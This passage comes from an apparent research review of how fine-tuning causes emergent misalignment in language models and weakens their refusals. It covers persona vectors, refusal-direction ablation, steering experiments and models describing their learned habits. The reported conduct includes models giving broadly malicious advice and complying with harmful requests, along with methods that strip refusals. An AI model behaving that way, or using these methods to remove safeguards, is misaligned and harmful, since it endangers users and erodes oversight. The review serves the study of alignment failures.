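The second part failed. For three of the features, the researchers had a language model write a suitable user prompt for each document and tidy the text without changing its content or tone. Training on 500 or 1,000 of these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers, using the same documents only as inspiration. With 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% misalignment with under 10% incoherent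 answers. Pairs inspired by documents for Gemma 3's feature worked about equally well on Gemma 2.

The villainous content matters, since synthetic pairs inspired by random web documents produced only 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3 under the same training settings. But the content also has to take a certain form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one, which would explain rather well why the stories failed. The writer of a fan page about a tyrant is not a tyrant, so a model can learn to continue the page without the assistant becoming one. When the training text shows the assistant itself giving cruel advice, a cruel character in that role explains the text well.

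It's also possible that the human-written text damaged the models before any malice could show. OpenAI suspected something similar of its own human-written data. The two kinds of training data differ in format and in who wrote them, and Vetter and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences.

There is independent evidence that format matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as code-completion tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions caused less misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. This doesn't show that format made the villain stories ineffective, because the comparison didn't include web documents. The missing experiment is to train on harmful advice that people wrote as direct answers to questions. If it causes misalignment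 as readily as the synthetic pairs do, the assistant format is probably what matters. If it doesn't, something about model-written text must be contributing, and the persona explanation doesn't explain why it would.

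## When does the persona explanation fail?

According to the persona explanation, a model becomes broadly malicious when a malicious character makes its training examples more likely. If so, the training examples alone should largely determine the outcome. Drake and Eberstadt found that in Qwen2.5-32B the outcome also depends on which weights training can change. They further found that pushing a model away from the persona during training can make it more misaligned.

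### Same data, different training method

Drake and Eberstadt trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on several datasets with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code, 100 times each, and counted answers that were both coherent and misaligned:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code (control) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
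| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice (control) | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The figures for code are averages over four training runs, and those for medical advice come from one run each. The runs behind the 3.4% average for LoRA varied widely. Three gave between 2.9% and 5.5%, and the fourth gave 0.1%, no more than its control. When LoRA used the same software, optimiser and learning rate as full fine-tuning, the gap remained (3.5% against 0.1%, one run). The gap may be specific to this model size, though, because LoRA training on insecure code never produced more than about 2% misaligned answers in the 7B and 14B versions.

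The persona explanation fits the medical rows. The code rows are harder to explain, because the same examples should favour the same character under either method. How explicit the harm is doesn't predict the results, even though bad medical advice is openly harmful and nothing in the insecure code states a harmful intent. Advice on extreme sports scored highest of four datasets for how explicit its harm was, yet full fine-tuning on it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers. Medical advice scored much lower and produced 21.7%, averaged over the chat and base models.

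### Transplanting the persona

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether their persona direction causes misalignment by taking it from one fine-tuned model and adding it to a second model that had only pretraining in common with the first. For example, they added a direction from a fine-tuned chat model to the raw base model. If the recipient then becomes misaligned, its own fine-tuning can't be the cause.

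Across three training runs, the transplant produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors of the same length, or roughly 23 answers in 800 instead of 9. The comparison excludes a fourth run because its source model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction from. The effect also appeared on twenty questions not used to find the direction, where the transplant into the base model produced 6.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for a random vector and 3.8% for no vector.

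Adding the same direction to the original chat model produced no misaligned answers in 800, although the persona vector built in that model had worked. This result is harder to explain, because LoRA training had made this same model misaligned, so the direction should work best there. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the direction contains parts specific to the fine-tuned model that don't represent misalignment in the original, but they haven't tested this.

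Removing a model's own direction had a larger effect. When Drake and Eberstadt did this to the medical-advice model, its misalignment fell from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction left it at about 22%, and removing the insecure-code model's direction didn't reduce it either. This suggests that the medical-advice model's misalignment depends partly on its own direction, though half of it remains without that direction and only one training run was tested.

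The failure of the code direction suggests that the datasets don't all bring out the same misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from four datasets, after rescaling the activations so that directions along which all text varies a lot would not dominate. The code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. These results again fit the looser version of the persona explanation, in which there are several misaligned personas.

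### Measuring erosion and amplification

The erosion explanation might account for the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning if one method wore away more safety training than the other. The two axes that Drake and Eberstadt used to compare erosion with amplification can test this. These are the cosines between each model's drift and the two axes, from one training run of each kind:

| Training | Drift towards base model | Drift towards persona | Misaligned answers |
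|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 0.75 | +0.11 | 4.75% |
| LoRA, secure code | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.25% |
| Full, insecure code | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.12% |
| Full, secure code | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.25% |

All four models moved about equally far back towards the base model, and only the misaligned one moved towards the persona.

The erosion measure is crude because the difference between a chat model and its base model includes everything that chat training changed. Drake and Eberstadt trained on plain text without the usual chat markers, which could explain much of the drift. They therefore also measured movement along a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Models trained on secure code moved further from refusal than those trained on insecure code, so erosion of refusal doesn't explain the misalignment either. The raw base model had no chat training to lose, yet 1.8% of its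 answers were misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, compared with 0.4% after training on secure code.

The amplification result also has a weakness, because the positive cosine appears on the same answers that Drake and Eberstadt used to compute the persona direction. On a separate set of answers, all the LoRA versions of the chat model moved slightly away from the persona, with cosines between −0.03 and −0.08, and the fully fine-tuned version moved further away, at −0.21. The insecure-code model was still closer to the persona than the secure-code model. The order of the models therefore seems reliable, but LoRA may amplify the persona only on some texts.

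### Why steering away can backfire

If a persona causes the misalignment, steering the model away from it during training seems like a sensible precaution. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the activations while they fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, and then switched the steering off to test them. Misalignment increased:

| Model | No steering | Away from persona | Random direction |
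|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 50% | 16–19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 28% | 12% |

The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size. Random directions lowered misalignment, so the increase is not a general effect of disturbing the activations.

Suppose, for example, that the model starts with a projection of 0.6 onto the persona direction, and the bad advice is easiest to reproduce at 1.6. If steering subtracts 1 throughout training, the weights have to raise the projection to 2.6 for it to be 1.6 after the subtraction. When the steering stops, the projection is 2.6, further towards the persona than the 1.6 that ordinary training would have produced. Drake and Eberstadt also propose that the optimiser compensates for the subtraction. They note that the result mirrors an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues, who *added* a persona vector during training and got a model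 with less of the trait.

So the result is evidence against a method of prevention more than against the persona explanation. If the direction had nothing to do with learning to give bad advice, the optimiser probably would not have restored it.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude more broadly that removing the persona works for insecure code and can backfire for openly harmful advice. When they ablated the direction throughout LoRA training on code, only 0.8–2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1–10.0% when they ablated a random direction. But the code and medical experiments differ in method as well as data, because the medical experiment subtracted the direction instead of ablating it. Training can compensate for subtraction by raising the projection onto the direction. Ablation prevents this because it sets the projection to zero whatever the weights are.

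This difference may matter more than the dataset. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so misalignment may have fallen partly because the model learned less. Separating the two possibilities would require ablating Drake and Eberstadt's direction while training on their medical data.

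### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference between training methods to capacity, meaning how freely training can change the model. With low-rank LoRA, the model can't easily build a new mechanism for writing insecure code. Strengthening an existing persona that is somewhat inclined to write such code is an easier way to lower the loss, and the persona then shows up everywhere. Full fine-tuning can build a mechanism just for the code, so the persona is unnecessary. For bad medical advice, they suggest that the task is so close to general misalignment that even full fine-tuning produces it.

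They tested whether the persona lowers the loss by adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of the direction $\hat{P}$ to the activations and measuring the slope:

$$s = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}L(h + \alpha\hat{P})\right|_{\alpha=0}$$

A negative slope means that strengthening the persona makes the training examples more likely. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, compared with roughly zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning it was −0.004, as expected if the model no longer needs the shortcut.

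However, the slope on *secure* code was −0.37, so most of the direction's contribution is unrelated to harm and may come from something more ordinary, such as a readiness to answer in code. Only the difference of 0.15 is specific to the insecure examples. Nadaf found a similar problem when measuring how strongly the first training step pushes a model towards misaligned answers. A step on insecure code pushed harder than one on the same code with an educational purpose, but a step on ordinary chat pushed harder than either.

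The account also predicts less misalignment at higher LoRA ranks, since they give the model more capacity. At the main learning rate this was true:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

The order was the same for ranks 1 and 64 at a higher learning rate, but reversed at a lower one, where the rank-1 model had learned nothing. The rank-64 models also fitted the training data better in every case. Drake and Eberstadt therefore treat rank and amount of learning as a single effect, because they can't separate the two.

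I would put more weight on another difficulty, that full fine-tuning may not have learned the task well. Its training loss was higher than LoRA's when both used the same software, about 0.21 against 0.16. When the fully fine-tuned models wrote coherent code, it was insecure 19.5% of the time, compared with 13.7% for a model trained on secure code, so any dedicated mechanism they learned seems weak. Drake and Eberstadt's best reply is a run at a lower learning rate, in which full fine-tuning matched LoRA's loss and still gave only 6 misaligned answers in 800. But about three quarters of its answers were code, which their scoring doesn't count as misaligned.

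Two tests gave evidence against alternative explanations. Misalignment never rose above 0.75% at any point checked during full fine-tuning, so the persona doesn't seem to appear early and then fade. Penalising large changes to the weights didn't bring out the persona either, so the size of the update is an unlikely explanation. Both tests used one training run.

A comparison of four datasets offers some further support. After full fine-tuning, the slope was steepest for medical advice, followed by financial advice, sports advice and insecure code, and misalignment followed the same order. But four items fall into a given order by chance once in 24 times, and each dataset had only one run. In the 7B model, medical training caused a lot of misalignment with almost no slope. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the direct route, in which the task itself leads to misalignment. Because the account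 allows two routes, it can explain either a steep slope or a flat one, so it needs an independent measure of which route a dataset will take. Their measure of the distance between a task and general misalignment was too weak to provide one.

The low rates of misalignment make these results harder to judge. One of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the automated judge's labels, and agreed with 60 of the 80 that the judge had labeled misaligned. This sample contained more suspicious answers than usual, and the same judge scored every model, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They matter more for the transplant, where the effect is less than two percentage points. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that a loss of ability can be scored as misalignment on standard tests.

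### Accounts that need no villain

Harmful behaviour might also spread because of how models store features. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so their directions have to overlap. If training moves the activations by $\epsilon$ along a feature direction $d_t$, the projection onto a harmful feature $d_h$ changes as well:

$$\Delta(h \cdot d_h) = \epsilon\,(d_t \cdot d_h)$$

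If the directions of the trained feature and the harmful feature have a cosine of 0.6, 60% of the change to the trained feature carries over to the harmful one, even if the harmful feature doesn't help with the training task.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to the training data and features linked to harmful behaviour. The two sets were closer together for datasets that cause emergent misalignment than for datasets that don't. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing random examples or those a language model judged harmful. The geometry therefore seems to contain information that isn't obvious from reading the examples,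 although most of the misalignment remained after filtering.

The geometric account is compatible with personas, since a toxic character could be one of the nearby features. But it allows the feature to become more active as a side effect, whereas in the persona explanation it does so because it helps the model fit the data. Wang and colleagues showed that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature lowers its loss on wrong advice. This favours the persona explanation for that model but doesn't rule out that some of the increase is a side effect.

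Neither account explains much about why a misaligned model answers one question badly and another well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict this from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They projected each question's activations onto 150 random directions and fitted a linear model to the harmlessness scores the fine-tuned model later received. On held-out questions, the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. The typical error fell from about 25 points to between 16 and 21 on a 100-point scale.

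The directions were random, so the result doesn't depend on having found the right persona. The result may partly reflect the subject of the question, since some subjects give a bad model more opportunity to cause harm. Fine-tuning also changed the activations on test questions in much the same way as on training prompts, and more so when the two had overlapped beforehand, which is closer to the leakage explanation. Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA, and only Qwen2.5-32B models for this part, so they can't say whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect.

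Li and colleagues report that a question's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer will be (summarised in Costa and Vicente, 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*). The relationship between distance and harm is different when a model is told to play an evil character, so fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to playing a villain.

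Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned on chemistry answers people had written on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. A malicious persona is unlikely to explain the effect of the upvoted answers, which looks more like the damage OpenAI suspected in its own models trained on human-written data.

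### A new character or a breakdown of character

Fine-tuning could put a worse character in the assistant's role, or it could make the model worse at playing characters in general. Costa and Vicente argue that the second also happens, and call it persona-model collapse.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The models also contradicted themselves more often when asked the same question in the same role. GPT-4o could still follow the answer format perfectly in a neutral task, so the changes weren't just a failure to follow the format.

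When given no role, most of the insecure-code models rated nearly all the moral values highly. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, those models gave low ratings to care and fairness. The misaligned models therefore don't answer like the toxic characters tested, which is a problem for the simplest persona explanation. But a questionnaire about values may not bring out the same behaviour as a request for advice.

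The evidence from activations is thinner. Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and computed the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the differences between characters spread across:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. The ratio is 10 when the variance is spread equally along ten directions and 1 when it all lies along one. Moving every character by the same amount towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two models' drops was only half a percentage point. The experiment included one training run of each kind and no test of whether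 the change affects behaviour.

Even if a new persona does appear, it may be inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. This difference between datasets is hard to explain with a single persona that training strengthens or weakens, although a misaligned persona might lie about itself.

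### Is the misalignment itself a mirage?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round caused misalignment, as expected. About 40 examples of safe advice removed most of it, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the safe advice seemed to have made the model resistant.

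The safe answers turned out to be much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They write in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared with this control, but in their results the model still realigned on the safe data, and only its resistance to the next round of bad data disappeared.

Rao and colleagues also checked a proposed internal warning sign, a sudden turn in the path the LoRA weights take during training, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. If $v_t$ is a LoRA vector at step $t$, the measure is the cosine between $v_{t-5} - v_t$ and $v_{t+5} - v_t$. It is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and rises towards +1 when they double back. They saw a turn at around step 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and later rounds showed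 many peaks and troughs in the measure whether the model was getting better or worse.

This is a good reason to distrust that particular signature. It has little bearing on OpenAI's toxic persona feature, which is measured from activations rather than the path of the weights, and which OpenAI tested by steering. The models, training method and data also differed.

The length problem is more relevant to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues realigned their insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code, and a difference in length or style could in principle have helped. But that difference would also have to explain why correct health advice worked almost as well, and why the toxic persona feature became less active at the same time. They did not claim that the realigned model would resist further bad data, the result that failed in Qwen. Repeating their experiment with answers of matched length,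 then training on insecure code again, would show whether the recovery in GPT-4o is as fragile as in Qwen.

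## Does fine-tuning erase a model's refusals or only stop triggering them?

Fine-tuning can also make a model help with requests that it used to refuse, even if nothing in the training data is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found this in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. They trained the model for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and then gave it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. These are the shares that scored 5:

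| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Both models are outdated, but the effect persists in much newer open models. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes without testing them. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might upset a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

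A fine-tuned model may stop refusing a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because that representation remains but no longer leads to a refusal. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but researchers with access to the model's activations can investigate which one applies.

### A direction for refusing

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction $r$ like a persona vector, by subtracting the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from those on 128 harmful ones. They took the activations at the chat template's fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. Each combination of layer and template token gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled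 refusals best on separate instructions.

Removing this direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B answered a request for three benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous. But describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering with any of them had a similar effect.

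Since $r$ contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, it might represent harmfulness rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the two separately and that each is easiest to read at a different token. At the request's last token, activations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the template's last token, where the model computes the first word of its answer, they group by whether the model refuses.

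A post with the same title describes a test of the difference. The researchers gave the model a harmless instruction, then asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The unchanged "No" is weak evidence, because steering towards refusal might itself favour that word. But that effect would not explain the change to "Certainly".

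### Safety in the first few words

Refusals also depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions. For each position $k$ in a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ:

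$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

Safety training had changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer much more than for later ones. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples also changed the first few tokens most. Qi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals for the same reason too, because safety training mainly affected these early tokens.

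A different training method can reduce this shallowness. With the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. The shallowness is also more in the model's behaviour than in what it represents. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmfulness is still easy to read from activations deep into a harmful answer if one inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's reply.

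In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether a fine-tuned model still represents harm by starting its answers with a refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Adding a phrase such as "I'm sorry" to the start of its answers cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. They infer that the representations of harm are intact, since the phrase contains no knowledge about safety.

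Making a model begin its answer with a refusal reduces harmful answers just as well in models that never had safety training. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama-2-7B base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Text that starts this way normally continues as a refusal whatever the request, so the drop is little evidence of whether the model represents the request as harmful.

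### Three measures of drift

Researchers use "representation drift" for several different measurements. Let $r_0$ be a direction in the original model and $r_1$ the same difference of averages in the fine-tuned one:

| What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Angle | $\cos\theta = \dfrac{r_0 \cdot r_1}{\lVert r_0 \rVert\,\lVert r_1 \rVert}$ |
| Strength | $\dfrac{r_1 \cdot r_0}{\lVert r_0 \rVert^2} = \dfrac{\lVert r_1 \rVert}{\lVert r_0 \rVert}\cos\theta$, the share of the original gap between harmful and harmless requests that remains along $r_0$ |
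| Effect | Change in the refusal rate when one adds or removes the same amount of the direction in each model |

The term can also mean the rotation of a whole subspace, as in *RefusalGuard* (2026), or movement of the weights, as in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026).

A direction can lose most of its strength by shrinking even if its angle doesn't change, and it can stay useful after turning a long way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by 54.4° on average. If the direction kept its length, 58% of the original gap would remain, which may be plenty for a classifier. Yet the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With a defence that kept this probability at 0.34–0.77, the direction turned by only 20.4°.

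A small turn can matter a great deal if all requests share a large component at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose harmful requests lie at 1 along the refusal direction and harmless ones at 0, and later layers produce a refusal above 0.5. All requests also have a shared component of 20. If fine-tuning turns every activation by 5° in this plane, the cosine is 0.996, which looks like no change. But harmful requests move to

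$$1 \times \cos 5^\circ - 20 \times \sin 5^\circ \approx -0.75$$

and harmless ones to −1.74. The gap between them is almost the same as before, yet neither kind triggers a refusal. If the later layers changed their threshold to match, the turn would have no effect at all.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found a similar pattern after training six open chat models on harmful examples. They tested a probe from each original model on its fine-tuned version. A randomly chosen harmful request still scored higher than a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But at its original threshold, the probe classified at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 measurements.

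Lee and colleagues found that base models without safety training separated the same requests almost as well as the chat models did, so the distinction comes from pretraining. A classifier that saw only which words a request contained scored about 84% on the same ranking measure. A probe that still works after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that safety training survived.

### Ordinary data, 138 times over

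*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of drift under harmless training. The team made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were three sets of general instructions (including Alpaca and Dolly), a set of maths problems and a set of medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, and 18 used full fine-tuning.

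For each original model, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, at the request's last token and at the template's last token. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Their main measure, retention, is the gap between the average scores of the two kinds of request, divided by the spread of the scores, as a share of its value in the original model. They count refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. These are the median retentions:

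| Measured with | Refusals weakened (84 models) | Refusals kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the request's last token | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Probe at the template's last token | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Original harmfulness direction | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Original refusal direction | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, activations at the request's last token still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. At the template's last token, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had stayed in place. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained at that token (rank correlation −0.87).

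The same pattern appears in individual requests. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B complied with a request to list tools for scraping email addresses. On a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1, this request went from 0.84 to 0.90 at its own last token but from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template's last token. The model still refused a request about stealing personal information, which went from 1.23 to 1.37 at its own last token and from 0.97 to 0.99 at the template's.

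Some of the change at the template's last token is unrelated to harm. A probe for whether a request was long or short also got worse there, to 0.72 where refusals survived and 0.58 where they weakened. The harmfulness probe fell much further than the length probe when refusals weakened, and it tracked refusals more closely. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered a median retention of 0.67, so part of the harmfulness probe's loss came from fine-tuning rearranging the information.

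The table also overstates how well the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives at the request's last token, because the two kinds of request came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. In the models with weakened refusals, retention on requests from other collections was 0.84 at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's last token. The probe can't be used to infer a refusal rate either, since five Gemma models retained only 0.42 to 0.50 at the template's last token even though their compliance had risen by at most 8 points.

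Smaller studies found similar results. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, *DataShield* (2026) found that fine-tuning one model on harmless data shifts its direction for compliance more than its direction for harmfulness. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that models that take spoken input still detect harm after such training but refuse less. Zhao and colleagues report that even training a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal representation of harmfulness.

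### Does the drift cause the lost refusals?

In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed over time, activations changed before most of the rise in compliance. After 25 of 200 training steps, retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, but compliance had risen by only 9 of an eventual 22 points. This order is consistent with the activation change causing the rise in compliance, but an earlier change could have caused both, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

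Guo and colleagues tested causation by copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. At the final layer, this restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. However, the model does little after that layer except convert activations into token probabilities, so copying the activation there practically copies the first word of the original model's answer.

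Lee and colleagues did the more informative test of copying at earlier layers, using their models trained on harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned when they copied in the original model's state at a layer about halfway through, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. Copying the state for a harmless request instead had almost no effect. The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the right input. But they copied the entire state, which includes much more than the refusal direction.

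Holding the direction in place during training is a more specific test. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. The refusal direction turned in all three, most sharply in the first pass through the data. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum \left| z_t - z_0 \right|$$

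Here $z_0$ and $z_t$ are the projections of a training token's activation onto the original refusal direction, before training and at step $t$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction turned less and the models stayed safer without doing worse on their tasks. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, they were safer still but learned less, so some of the benefit at those settings may come from weaker training overall. The version of the method that defends best also adds about 1,000 safety examples. These may teach refusal directly, so its results are weaker evidence about the direction.

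*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) instead adds the original refusal direction to a Llama-2 chat model after fine-tuning on medical data. This cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%, so the old direction still had an effect in the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model still refused plain harmful requests before this change.

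The evidence for open models favours the second explanation, that fine-tuning only stops triggering refusals. The models still represent the request as harmful, but that representation leads to a refusal less often. Guo and colleagues' repair experiments fit this, since ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples. No test has yet restored only the component along the refusal direction, at the template's last token, in a model that lost its refusals through harmless training. If refusals returned, the drift Cao and colleagues measured would be a cause of the lost refusals and not just a sign of them.

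None of these studies examined the internals of a closed model, and nobody appears to have published such a test for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in which Qi and colleagues found the effect. Their explanation could well hold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in five model families with different safety training. OpenAI did analyze GPT-4o, but that work concerned emergent misalignment, which amplification of a harmful character explains better than erosion does.

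The size of the effect is harder to generalize because it depends on the training method, which API customers may not know. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B trained on 100 Alpaca examples gave harmful answers 75.4% of the time after full fine-tuning and 2.4% after LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt, however, trained on insecure code and found more misalignment with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

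There is also little evidence on models that reason before answering. Cao and colleagues tested a Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. After fine-tuning, harmfulness was still just as readable from the activations at the request's last token. But after training on general instructions, the model almost stopped reasoning, so they could not tell how much of the change in its answers was a change in refusal.

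## How can a fine-tuned model describe habits it was never told about?

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their new habits, even when nothing in the training data describes them. For example, GPT-4o rated its alignment at 40 out of 100 after training on insecure code. Researchers first saw this through fine-tuning APIs and concluded that such models have a kind of self-awareness. Later work on open models found a simple change behind some of these reports, and people disagree about whether "self-awareness" is still the right word.

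### Working out a city from its distances

Work on this question began with facts about the world. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five hidden ones, which were given names like "City 50337". One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no single example revealed which city was hidden.

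After about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had learned to pick a common food in the unnamed city, giving the right answer a probability of 57% even though the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

This is out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model's use of facts or patterns that its training data implied but never stated. Models also did this with arithmetic. After training only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, they could often write its definition, and they could work out the input from an output. In another task, models trained on single flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time with 90% confidence. Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the models' answers which coin the models had trained on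 in 22 of 24 cases.

They inferred that the models had learned the hidden fact during fine-tuning and did not work it out when asked, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. A model that can't name the city with the examples in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them while it answers. They suggested that the codename might give the model a place to store the fact, and hoped that others would look inside a model to see how.

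### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

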